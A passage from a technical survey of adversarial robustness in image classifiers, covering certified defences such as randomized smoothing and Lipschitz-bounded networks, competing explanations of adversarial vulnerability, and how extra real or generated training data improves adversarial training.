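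|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing for the images it rejects | 72.35% | 829 on average |

Of the 51 passes, 50 choose the label by vote and one tests it. The guarantee holds on average over future images and over the sample used to set the threshold, but not for each image or class. It also assumes that the original images resemble the sample. Ordinary smoothing has at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate on any image an attacker might pick, because the error comes only from sampling the noise. With a proxy, some images may be wrongly approved nearly every time, as long as they are rare enough. That may suit someone filtering many inputs, but it offers little to someone who needs to protect one particular picture.

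Discarding votes can also invalidate a certificate. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider systems that drop noisy copies on which the network has low confidence and count only the rest. If such a system drops nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest agree, the theorem's p_A is 0.09, because it is measured over all the copies. Using 0.9 instead gives an invalid radius.

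They give an example with one input value and σ = 1. The filter keeps noisy copies below −1, which get label 0, and above 1, which get label 1. At an input of −0.1, label 0 wins 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the usual formula returns a radius of 0.19. But the vote flips at 0, only 0.1 away. If the dropped copies count in the total, the shares are 18.4% and 13.6%, and

R = ½ × (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ × (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1

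which is exactly right. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the claimed radii of a published filter. The repair costs no extra passes, although it often gives smaller radii.

### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Another way to avoid the sampling is to build a network whose output can't change quickly. A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if changing its input by some length never changes its output by more than K times that length. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this gives a certificate from a single pass. For L2 perturbations, the radius is

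(largest logit − second largest logit) / (√2 K)

The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes the gap between two logits lowers one and raises the other by equal amounts. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and K = 1, the gap is 2 and the radius is 1.41.

Every standard convolutional network has such a constant, but the usual bound on it is far too large to certify a useful radius. Szegedy and colleagues' layer bounds for AlexNet multiply to about 790,000, so the same gap of 2 would certify a radius of less than two millionths. The remedy is to use only layers with a constant of at most 1, which keeps their product at most 1, and to train for large gaps between the logits.

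*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion weights. Its layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Other steps move features to neighbouring positions in the image or replace some values with their absolute values. None of these operations can push two inputs further apart. Earlier designs spent much of their computation on keeping the matrices orthogonal. *LipNeXt* instead updates each matrix by a small approximate rotation and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

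| Dataset | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, same network | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, trained for small radii | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for large radii | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

A radius of 36/255 is an L2 length of 0.14 for the whole perturbation, though it is written like a per-pixel limit. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, a perturbation of that length changes each color value by less than a tenth of a step on the 0–255 scale.

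Smoothing remains well ahead on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, Carlini and colleagues' method reaches 52.4% certified accuracy, more than twice LipNeXt's 22.4%. At 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 56.08% for ordinary smoothing and 41.2% for LipNeXt. But LipNeXt needs one pass instead of thousands, and its certificate has no sampling error. It also improves on the best earlier network of its kind, which certified 14.2% at a radius of 1. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%.

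Dhar and colleagues combine bounded layers with internal noise and report higher certified accuracy, including 41.1% on ImageNet at a radius of 1 and 24.8% at 2. These figures are hard to rely on for two reasons. First, their certificate requires the whole network to have a constant of at most 2, which they infer from the same bound on each block. But two blocks that each double a change can together quadruple it, so the inference doesn't hold. Second, their ImageNet baseline appears to place Cohen and colleagues' results at half the correct radius. At σ = 0.25, it shows 0% at a radius of 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49%.

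### Outside the certificate

None of these certificates covers a change larger than its radius, even if a person could still easily recognize the object. For example, turning a black patch of 20 by 20 pixels white alters less than 1% of an ImageNet picture, but the change has an L2 norm of about 35.

A certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable. As Brau and colleagues note, if a network is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the surrounding ball. Certified accuracy on a test set excludes such cases because the true labels are known. In deployment the true labels are unknown, and a large radius is no evidence that the predicted label is correct or the reported confidence accurate.

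The certificate is also centred on the image the system receives, which an attacker may already have changed. If the change was smaller than the certified radius, the original image would have received the same label. A larger change may have moved the image deep into another class's region, where the system can certify the wrong label with a large radius.

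## 2018 to now: competing explanations of why the weakness persists

Researchers still disagree about why deep networks have this weakness. The linear explanation describes how many small pixel changes can add up to a large effect, but it doesn't explain why training produces networks that respond to such changes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues traced the weakness to the training data. They argued that natural images contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change. Ordinary training favors any pattern that improves accuracy, including ones people can't see.

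They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

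A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Tsipras and colleagues' model, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, contains both robust and non-robust features. The strong feature scores 0.90 on the first measure, and the average of the weak ones, once rescaled, scores 0.95. An L-infinity attack of 0.06 lowers the strong feature's score only to 0.84 but lowers the weak average's to −0.95. Ordinary training favors the weak average because the training loss does not depend on the second measure.

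### Training on relabelled images

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could help:

1. Take a training image, such as a frog, and choose a target class, such as "horse".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the frog as a horse.
3. Give the perturbed image the label "horse".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

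The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, one fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

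The last row is the strongest evidence. With fixed targets, every frog in the training set has the label "horse", so a network that learned from the visible content would label test frogs as horses and get nearly everything wrong. The trained network's 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the perturbations, which must contain information that also helps classify real frogs and horses.

The result for random targets is less clear. An attack can also push a robust feature slightly towards the target class, and when the labels are otherwise random, a model can benefit from learning even that faint signal. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear model on ten provably robust features. After training on the random-target set, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, so robust features explain a good part of that result. After training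 on the fixed-target set, it reached 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

Non-robust features would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations.

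They worked out one case exactly. Two classes have normal distributions with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, and the most accurate classifier answers with the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Suppose the first coordinate of μ is 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The classifier then gives the coordinates weights of 1 and 250. It is almost never wrong, but the mean of each class lies only 0.10 from the decision boundary. Adversarial training replaces Σ with

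Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where λ falls as the training budget rises. At 1/λ = 0.1 the weights become 0.84 and 0.94, and the distance to the boundary grows to 0.74. Accuracy drops to about 87%, because the classifier has given up most of what the second coordinate could tell it. The example resembles boundary tilting, except that here the low-variance direction carries real information about the class.

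### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that networks also have adversarial examples with no such information in them. The attack uses the network under attack and ten others with the same design and different random starting weights. Each step lowers the sum of two losses:

loss of the attacked network on the target class + average loss of the ten others on the true class

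The resulting image fools one network, while the others still classify it as the original object. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using fixed targets. Its last two columns show results for a new network trained on the relabelled images.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a freshly trained network | Test images given the true label | Test images given the shifted label |
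|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned the visible content and called most frogs horses. The perturbations had taught it nothing about real images.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a linear classifier withstands L-infinity changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a change of 0.01 could then make it misclassify almost every test image. It had still been robust after one pass through the data. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to change its answer sharply between nearly identical images.

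Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a useful non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a function that matches it on all real images but changes erratically when those images are slightly perturbed. This function meets the formal definition, so every dataset has useful non-robust features. The relabelling experiment avoids this problem because such a function would not help a new network classify real images.

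Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from features, and that fixing the bugs won't remove the weakness as long as some do. They also pointed out that their account of transfer predicts perturbations that don't carry over to other models and contain nothing useful for training a new one.

### Telling features from bugs

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues looked for a way to tell which kind of adversarial example an attack has produced. They reasoned that a network trained on randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images should come to rely on features that survive those operations, so a perturbation that uses the same features should survive them too. They applied the training augmentations to CIFAR-10 images attacked at 16/255. Ordinary PGD images kept the target label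 95.1% of the time, while images from Nakkiran's attack kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the true label 85.7% of the time.

Their measure for a single attack image uses four more networks with the same design and training but different random seeds. They average the four networks' output probabilities and compute

(distance between the average outputs for the original and the perturbed image) / (typical distance for two clean images of the same two classes)

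The distance is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree. A value near 1 means the attack also changes the other networks' predictions, for example from frog to horse. Crawford and colleagues call an image an adversarial bug when the value is near 0, meaning the other networks' predictions barely change. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

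| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not listed |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not listed |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not listed | not listed | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not listed | not listed | 3.5% |

At the standard perturbation budget of 8/255, nearly every PGD attack on an ordinary network changes something that other networks also respond to. Bugs specific to one network matter more for small attacks and for adversarially trained networks.

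The measure assumes that networks with different seeds learn nearly the same features, so that whatever fools only one of them can't be a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues say that this assumption may fail for designs whose results vary a lot between training runs, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuous scale. The measure has two other problems. A flaw common to every network of one design would count as a feature. And a perturbation that only just crosses one network's boundary may not cross another's, even if both use the same feature. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that their perturbations transferred far better when enlarged, so some of the "bugs" at 1/255 may be weak attacks on features.

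Sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, offers a more informative comparison. It roughly halved the share of bugs at 1/255 and 3/255. But the average L2 perturbation needed to alter the features was 0.38, the same as for ordinary training, while for adversarial training it was 1.61. So it seems possible to remove many of the bugs and leave the features just as fragile.

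Crawford and colleagues also weakened another result from Ilyas and colleagues, who had built a "robust" training set in addition to the relabelled images. To make it, Ilyas and colleagues adjusted unrelated images until their activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the original images. Ordinary training on this set made a network somewhat robust, apparently because the fragile features were gone. When Crawford and colleagues replicated the experiment, the network kept 42.2% accuracy against perturbations of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for the adversarially trained network. Most successful attacks on it at 8/255 changed features, so ordinary training had found fragile features even in the filtered images.

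### Arguments that no classifier can escape

Several papers from 2018 looked for the cause in high-dimensional geometry rather than in how networks are trained. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the artificial task of telling whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet a gradient search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, no two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were closer than 1.25.

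They proved that some of this is unavoidable for a classifier that makes any errors. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. The errors are hardest to reach when they all sit together in a cap at one end of the sphere. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost that far. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% limits the distance to 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million limits it to 0.23.

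A classifier with no errors escapes the limit, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. It was a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. It is perfect if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them did. After training on one million, most were outside that range, but random test points still revealed no errors. A random point has a little of its length in every direction, so the α values that are too large and too small average out. An attacker can put all of the length in one bad direction.

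Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They assume that the probability density of a class never exceeds some limit U. For any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half of all possible images, a random image of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

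1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If the images of a class were spread evenly over all possible pixel values, U would be 1, and at least 93% of them would be misclassified or vulnerable at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

Real classes are very different. Suppose the images of a class used only half of each pixel's range, which would still allow almost any kind of noise. U would then be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. Two random points among all possible CIFAR-10 images are typically only about 23 apart. Photographs are far more concentrated than this, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them at any ε of interest. Shafahi and colleagues note that the bound is especially weak for L-infinity attacks, and conclude that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions.

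Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed, more realistically, that a smooth generator produces the images from random normal vectors. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then limits robustness. If a classifier labels 10% of the generated images "cat", at most Φ(−1.28 − 1), or 1.1%, of all generated images are "cat" images whose vectors lie more than one unit from any vector with a different label. So nearly nine in ten "cat" vectors lie within one unit of a vector with another label, which is a short distance given that a random vector with 100 entries has a length of about 10. If the generator turns small changes in the vector into small changes in the image, most "cat" images are close to an image with another label.

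The weakness of this argument is its assumption that images come from a continuous generator. Such a generator, if it can draw both cats and dogs, must also draw everything in between, so the nearest image with another label may really show something else. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that real datasets instead have gaps between the classes.

These theorems cover every possible classifier, including a person. People still recognise a frog in an image perturbed by 8/255, so either real images break the theorems' assumptions or the true limits on robustness lie above the standard perturbation budgets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists similar reservations about the sphere results: real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere, and no norm exactly matches human perception.

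*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a family of theories, including Gilmer and colleagues', as deriving adversarial examples from ordinary test errors. If CIFAR-10 networks were already at the limit these theories imply, they could become more robust only by making fewer errors on clean images. Adversarial training increases those errors, yet it moves the decision boundary several times farther from the images. Ordinary networks must therefore be far from any limit of this kind, and geometry alone can't explain why they fail so easily.

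### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a limit that depends on the size of the network. It applies to networks that fit noisy training labels more closely than the noise should allow. Let n be the number of training images, d the number of input values, p the number of weights, and g the amount by which the training error lies below the noise level. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the network's Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which its output can change, satisfies

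L ≥ g √(nd/p)

The argument runs as follows:

1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function that changes slowly is almost constant. Its chance of differing from its average by more than t is at most 2 exp(−dt²/2cL²), where c depends on the distribution. This property is called isoperimetry.
2. To fit the noise, the function has to rise and fall with the random errors in n labels. For any one function chosen in advance, the chance of this shrinks exponentially with g²nd/L².
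3. A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) functions that differ noticeably. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about g²nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

A smooth fit therefore needs about nd weights, or 154 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Counting only the 216 directions that hold most of the variance reduces this to about 11 million.

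The law rests on assumptions about both the inputs and the labels. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extended the result to inputs without isoperimetry, but the assumption of label noise is harder to remove. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the law with explicit constants, so its guarantees can be checked. If the labels are +1 and −1 and 1% of them are random errors, the noise level is about 0.04, which g can't exceed. For 95% certainty, the theorem then requires about 15 million training images. Its constants are therefore too loose for CIFAR-10, and only the way the limit scales with n, d and p is informative.

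A steep slope somewhere doesn't prove that a typical image has an adversarial example near it. Nakkiran's black and white squares show the mechanism most clearly, because the network became fragile only as it fitted the wrong labels. The effect should be much weaker in a dataset with few wrong labels.

### The inputs a network confidently accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) that networks are fragile because they assign far too many inputs to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the confidence until it passes 90%.

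They then measure how many directions the samples spread over. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions of the samples, the participation ratio is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

It is 10 when ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 when one direction dominates. The table gives approximate values for a typical class.

| Images | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet (150,528 values) |
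|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the class | 10 | 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | 3,060 | over 130,000 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | 250 | not listed |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. The paper plots this relationship but gives no correlation coefficient. Random images also lay farther from the manifold when its ratio was lower. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which a set that fills nearly all of the space is close to every image, including photographs of other classes. For the most robust networks, samples from the classes with the lowest ratios began to look like horses, dogs and deer, while samples from the ordinary network looked like noise.

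CLIP gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that matched a caption much better than real photographs do. The ratio was over 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a meaningless string of letters. CLIP evidently gives high match scores to a vast range of noise-like images, whatever the text. But since the ratio hardly depends on the concept, it is unclear what it measures.

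One possible explanation for the correlation across the 18 networks is the noise from which the samples start. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to the noise before it is 90% confident in any class, so each sample stays almost identical to its starting image. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,072/(1 + 3,072/1,000,000), or 3,063, and the measured value is 3,060. A robust network requires larger changes, which overwrite more of the noise and should lower the ratio whether or not the shape of the manifold causes the robustness.

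The paper's appendices don't rule this out. In one, Salvatore and colleagues start from photographs instead of noise, but they report only the distance to the manifold for a single class, not the participation ratio. Another shows that samples from ordinary networks have the flat spectrum of white noise, with variances near 0.1, compared with 0.083 in every direction for uniform noise. If the samples for a fragile network started from photographs, they would change so little that their participation ratio would probably stay near that of photographs.

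The word "dimension" is also used loosely here. Strictly, each of these sets has all 3,072 dimensions, even for robust networks, because a network that is more than 90% confident about an image remains so after any sufficiently small change. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples from one method spread over those dimensions. Despite these objections, ordinary networks do give confident labels to images very close to any random noise, and robust networks do so less readily. This differs from human vision, but it may be another symptom of the weakness rather than its cause.

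### The boundary around one image

Measurements that start from real photographs avoid the problem with noise. In November 2026, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues mapped the surroundings of 100 CIFAR-10 test images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, until they had 50.

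The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. A perturbation of L2 length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions fooled an ordinary network on every image. A network adversarially trained against perturbations of that size was 65.4% accurate along the worst direction and 87.2% along the tenth, compared with 90.8% on clean images.

They also tried random mixtures of the 50 directions and usually found the boundary only slightly farther away. This suggests a large connected region of wrong answers near each image, which contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' early guess that wrong answers lie in scattered pockets. The distances may be somewhat too low because the researchers left out mixtures that went outside the valid pixel range before reaching the boundary, which were as many as 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network.

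An exactly linear classifier couldn't produce this result. With ten classes, the label it gives an image depends on nine differences between logits, so after at most nine perpendicular directions, no further one would change the label. The other 41 or more must come from the network's non-linearity, although the network can still be nearly linear along each short path.

Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature at boundary points for 50 of the images. It curved both ways at every point, and much more strongly within the directions their attack had found than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary and, for eight of the ten classes, made the wrong labels around an image more varied. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. Flattening and greater distance occurred together, so these measurements don't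 establish whether one causes the other.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

Several of these accounts can be true of the same network. Crawford and colleagues found both features and bugs, and a fragile feature can lie in a direction where photographs hardly vary, as boundary tilting requires. Many such features would also put the boundary close to the input in many perpendicular directions, as Paiton and colleagues observed. A shortage of training data could make any of these problems worse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds another possible cause, superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so that the features interfere with one another.

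The bug and feature explanations predict different results from averaging several separately trained networks. Averaging should greatly reduce the weakness if bugs are the main cause, because a bug in one network would be absent from the others, but it should help little if the networks share fragile features. The evidence favours features at the standard perturbation limit, where nearly all ordinary PGD attacks on one network also changed the combined output of four others.

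Correcting wrong training labels would help distinguish the features account from the law of robustness. If networks are fragile because they fit noise, as the law suggests, the correction should make them smoother. It would leave fragile features in place, since these predict the correct labels. The inevitability theorems, where their assumptions hold, imply that no training method can raise robustness above a certain level. Neither people nor the best defended networks show any sign of such a limit at the standard perturbation budgets.

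Salvatore and colleagues make the boldest prediction, that no network can become robust without a lower-dimensional manifold. None of the networks they tested was trained specifically to reduce the manifold's dimension. A direct test would be to train a network to reject noise-like images, without using adversarial examples, and then attack it on photographs. If the participation ratio fell but the network was still easy to fool, a lower dimension would not be enough for robustness.

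## 2018 to now: more data, larger networks and the plateau

Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks on a much larger share of their training images than of new images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were too few. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), they looked for a simple case in which they could prove that robustness needs more examples.

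### Why robustness can need more examples

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and an image with d values is

x = yθ + σ × noise

where θ is a fixed pattern with entries of about size 1, and the noise is an independent standard normal number for each value. The scale σ grows as the fourth root of d, so the noise in any single value swamps the pattern. A simple way to learn θ is to average yx over the training examples. The classifier uses this average, w, as its weights and answers with the sign of w·x.

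Suppose d is 3,072, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 4. One training example is enough for about 99.9% clean accuracy, because the score w·x combines weak evidence from thousands of values. An attacker who may change every value by 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|). With one example, w is mostly noise and that sum is about 10,100, so the attack subtracts about 5,050 from a typical score of 3,070, and accuracy falls to about 2%. Averaging ten examples removes much of the noise from w, which reduces the sum to about 4,000 and raises accuracy under the same attack above 99%.

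With n training examples, each weight has noise of about σ/√n, so an attack with budget ε can shift the classifier's score, which is about d, by roughly εdσ/√n. The classifier withstands the attack once n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is on the order of ε²√d. One example is enough for clean accuracy, however large d is.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a cleverer learner could not do much better. Any method needs at least a constant times ε²√d / log d examples. The proof treats θ as random and goes as follows:

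1. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is some vector m. Given the evidence, new images of the two classes come from normal distributions centred on m and −m.
2. With few examples the evidence is weak, so every entry of m is small. If none exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract m from images of the first class and add it to images of the second.
3. Both distributions are then centred on zero and identical, so no classifier can beat guessing.

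The attack uses one fixed perturbation per class and works against every classifier, so even this simple model has universal perturbations that transfer.

The extra examples are not always necessary. In a second model, every value of x is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. MNIST digits are close to this case. When Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer in front of an MNIST network, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

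### Unlabelled images

People would have to label all those extra images, unless labels matter less for robustness than for accuracy. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argued that they do, since robustness mainly requires the answer to stay the same near each image. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
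2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new network on both sets with TRADES, the form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output.

In Schmidt and colleagues' model, this works even if the first classifier makes many mistakes. If 90% of its labels are right, the wrong 10% cancel an equal number of right ones, which leaves 80% of the signal, while the noise still averages out over the whole set. Carmon and colleagues proved that the procedure needs only as many true labels as ordinary learning does, with unlabelled images making up the rest of the data.

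For CIFAR-10 they took 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. Their network kept 62.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, against 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images, and RobustBench now lists it at 59.53%. On SVHN, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones added at most one point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled ones did.

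### Generated images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced it with images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. An ordinary classifier labelled the generated images, as in robust self-training. With 100 million of them, robust accuracy reached 66.10%, compared with 57.14% for the same architecture without extra images and 65.87% with real ones.

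This is odd at first, because the generator was trained only on data that was also available to the classifier. Gowal and colleagues argue that cropping or recolouring a picture gives something close to the original, whereas a generator fills in the space between the originals. They tested the idea with a very crude generator, a normal distribution fitted to the pixels of each class. Its samples are extremely blurry, yet mixing some into training raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that training on a million generated images alone was better than training on the 50,000 originals alone.

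The quality of the generated images matters too. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept nearly the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model. With one million generated images, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 63.35%, almost exactly what Gowal and colleagues had reached on that architecture with 100 million. With 50 million images and a larger network, the score rose to 70.69%. The generated images also eliminated robust overfitting.

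The table gives RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
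| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Larger networks explain only part of the rise. On the same network, WideResNet-28-10, the methods from 2019, 2021 and 2023 score 59.53%, 63.38% and 67.31%.

Some of the progress may be specific to CIFAR-10. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that the generated images closely resemble the test images, and that the test images with the closest matches benefit most. Training on only the most similar 1% of generated images could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. Selecting those images requires the test set, so it isn't usable in practice, but the result suggests that the leaderboard overstates how robust these networks would be on less familiar images.

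### ImageNet and web-scale training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used far more real images. With their method, AdvXL, they trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. These pictures have no class labels, so the network learned to match each perturbed picture to its caption, using a fixed text encoder from CLIP.

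Full adversarial training on that scale would have taken about 20 times as much computation as they used. They saved most of it by training first on pictures shrunk to 84 pixels a side, with only two attack steps per picture, and then briefly on full-sized pictures with three steps. The network reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, up from an earlier record of 59.6%, with 83.9% clean accuracy. They trained it only against L-infinity attacks, but it also kept 70.4% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.

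The largest networks needed more data to do much better than the next size down. On ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, going from a base-sized to a large transformer raised accuracy under PGD from 52.5% to 54.7%, but going from large to huge raised it only to 54.9%. On a 13-million-image version of ImageNet, going from large to huge raised it from 58.3% to 60.5%. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of a limit as they scaled up. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has since reported 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, using generated images. AdvXL's score comes from 5,000 test images, so a difference of half a point could be chance.

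The evidence that scale improves robustness without adversarial training is weaker. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models and found that ten times as many weights lowered the success rate of attacks by about 13 points. But the attacks were random noise, masks, pasted objects and common corruptions, none of which uses the network's gradient. Networks trained without adversarial training can tolerate such changes and still fail completely under PGD.

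### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go on CIFAR-10. They trained more than 200 WideResNets of different sizes on different amounts of generated data, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. B and E depend on the quality of the images, which the researchers measured with FID, a standard score F that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match:

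B = 9.89 (1 + F)^−0.28 and E = 0.48 (1 + F)^0.16

Their best network has 366 million weights and saw 500 million generated samples, drawn from 300 million different images. Their best generator has an F of 1.65. With these values the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which add up to 0.70. A straight line fitted to their results converts loss to accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L

This gives 73% to 74%, and the real network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack.

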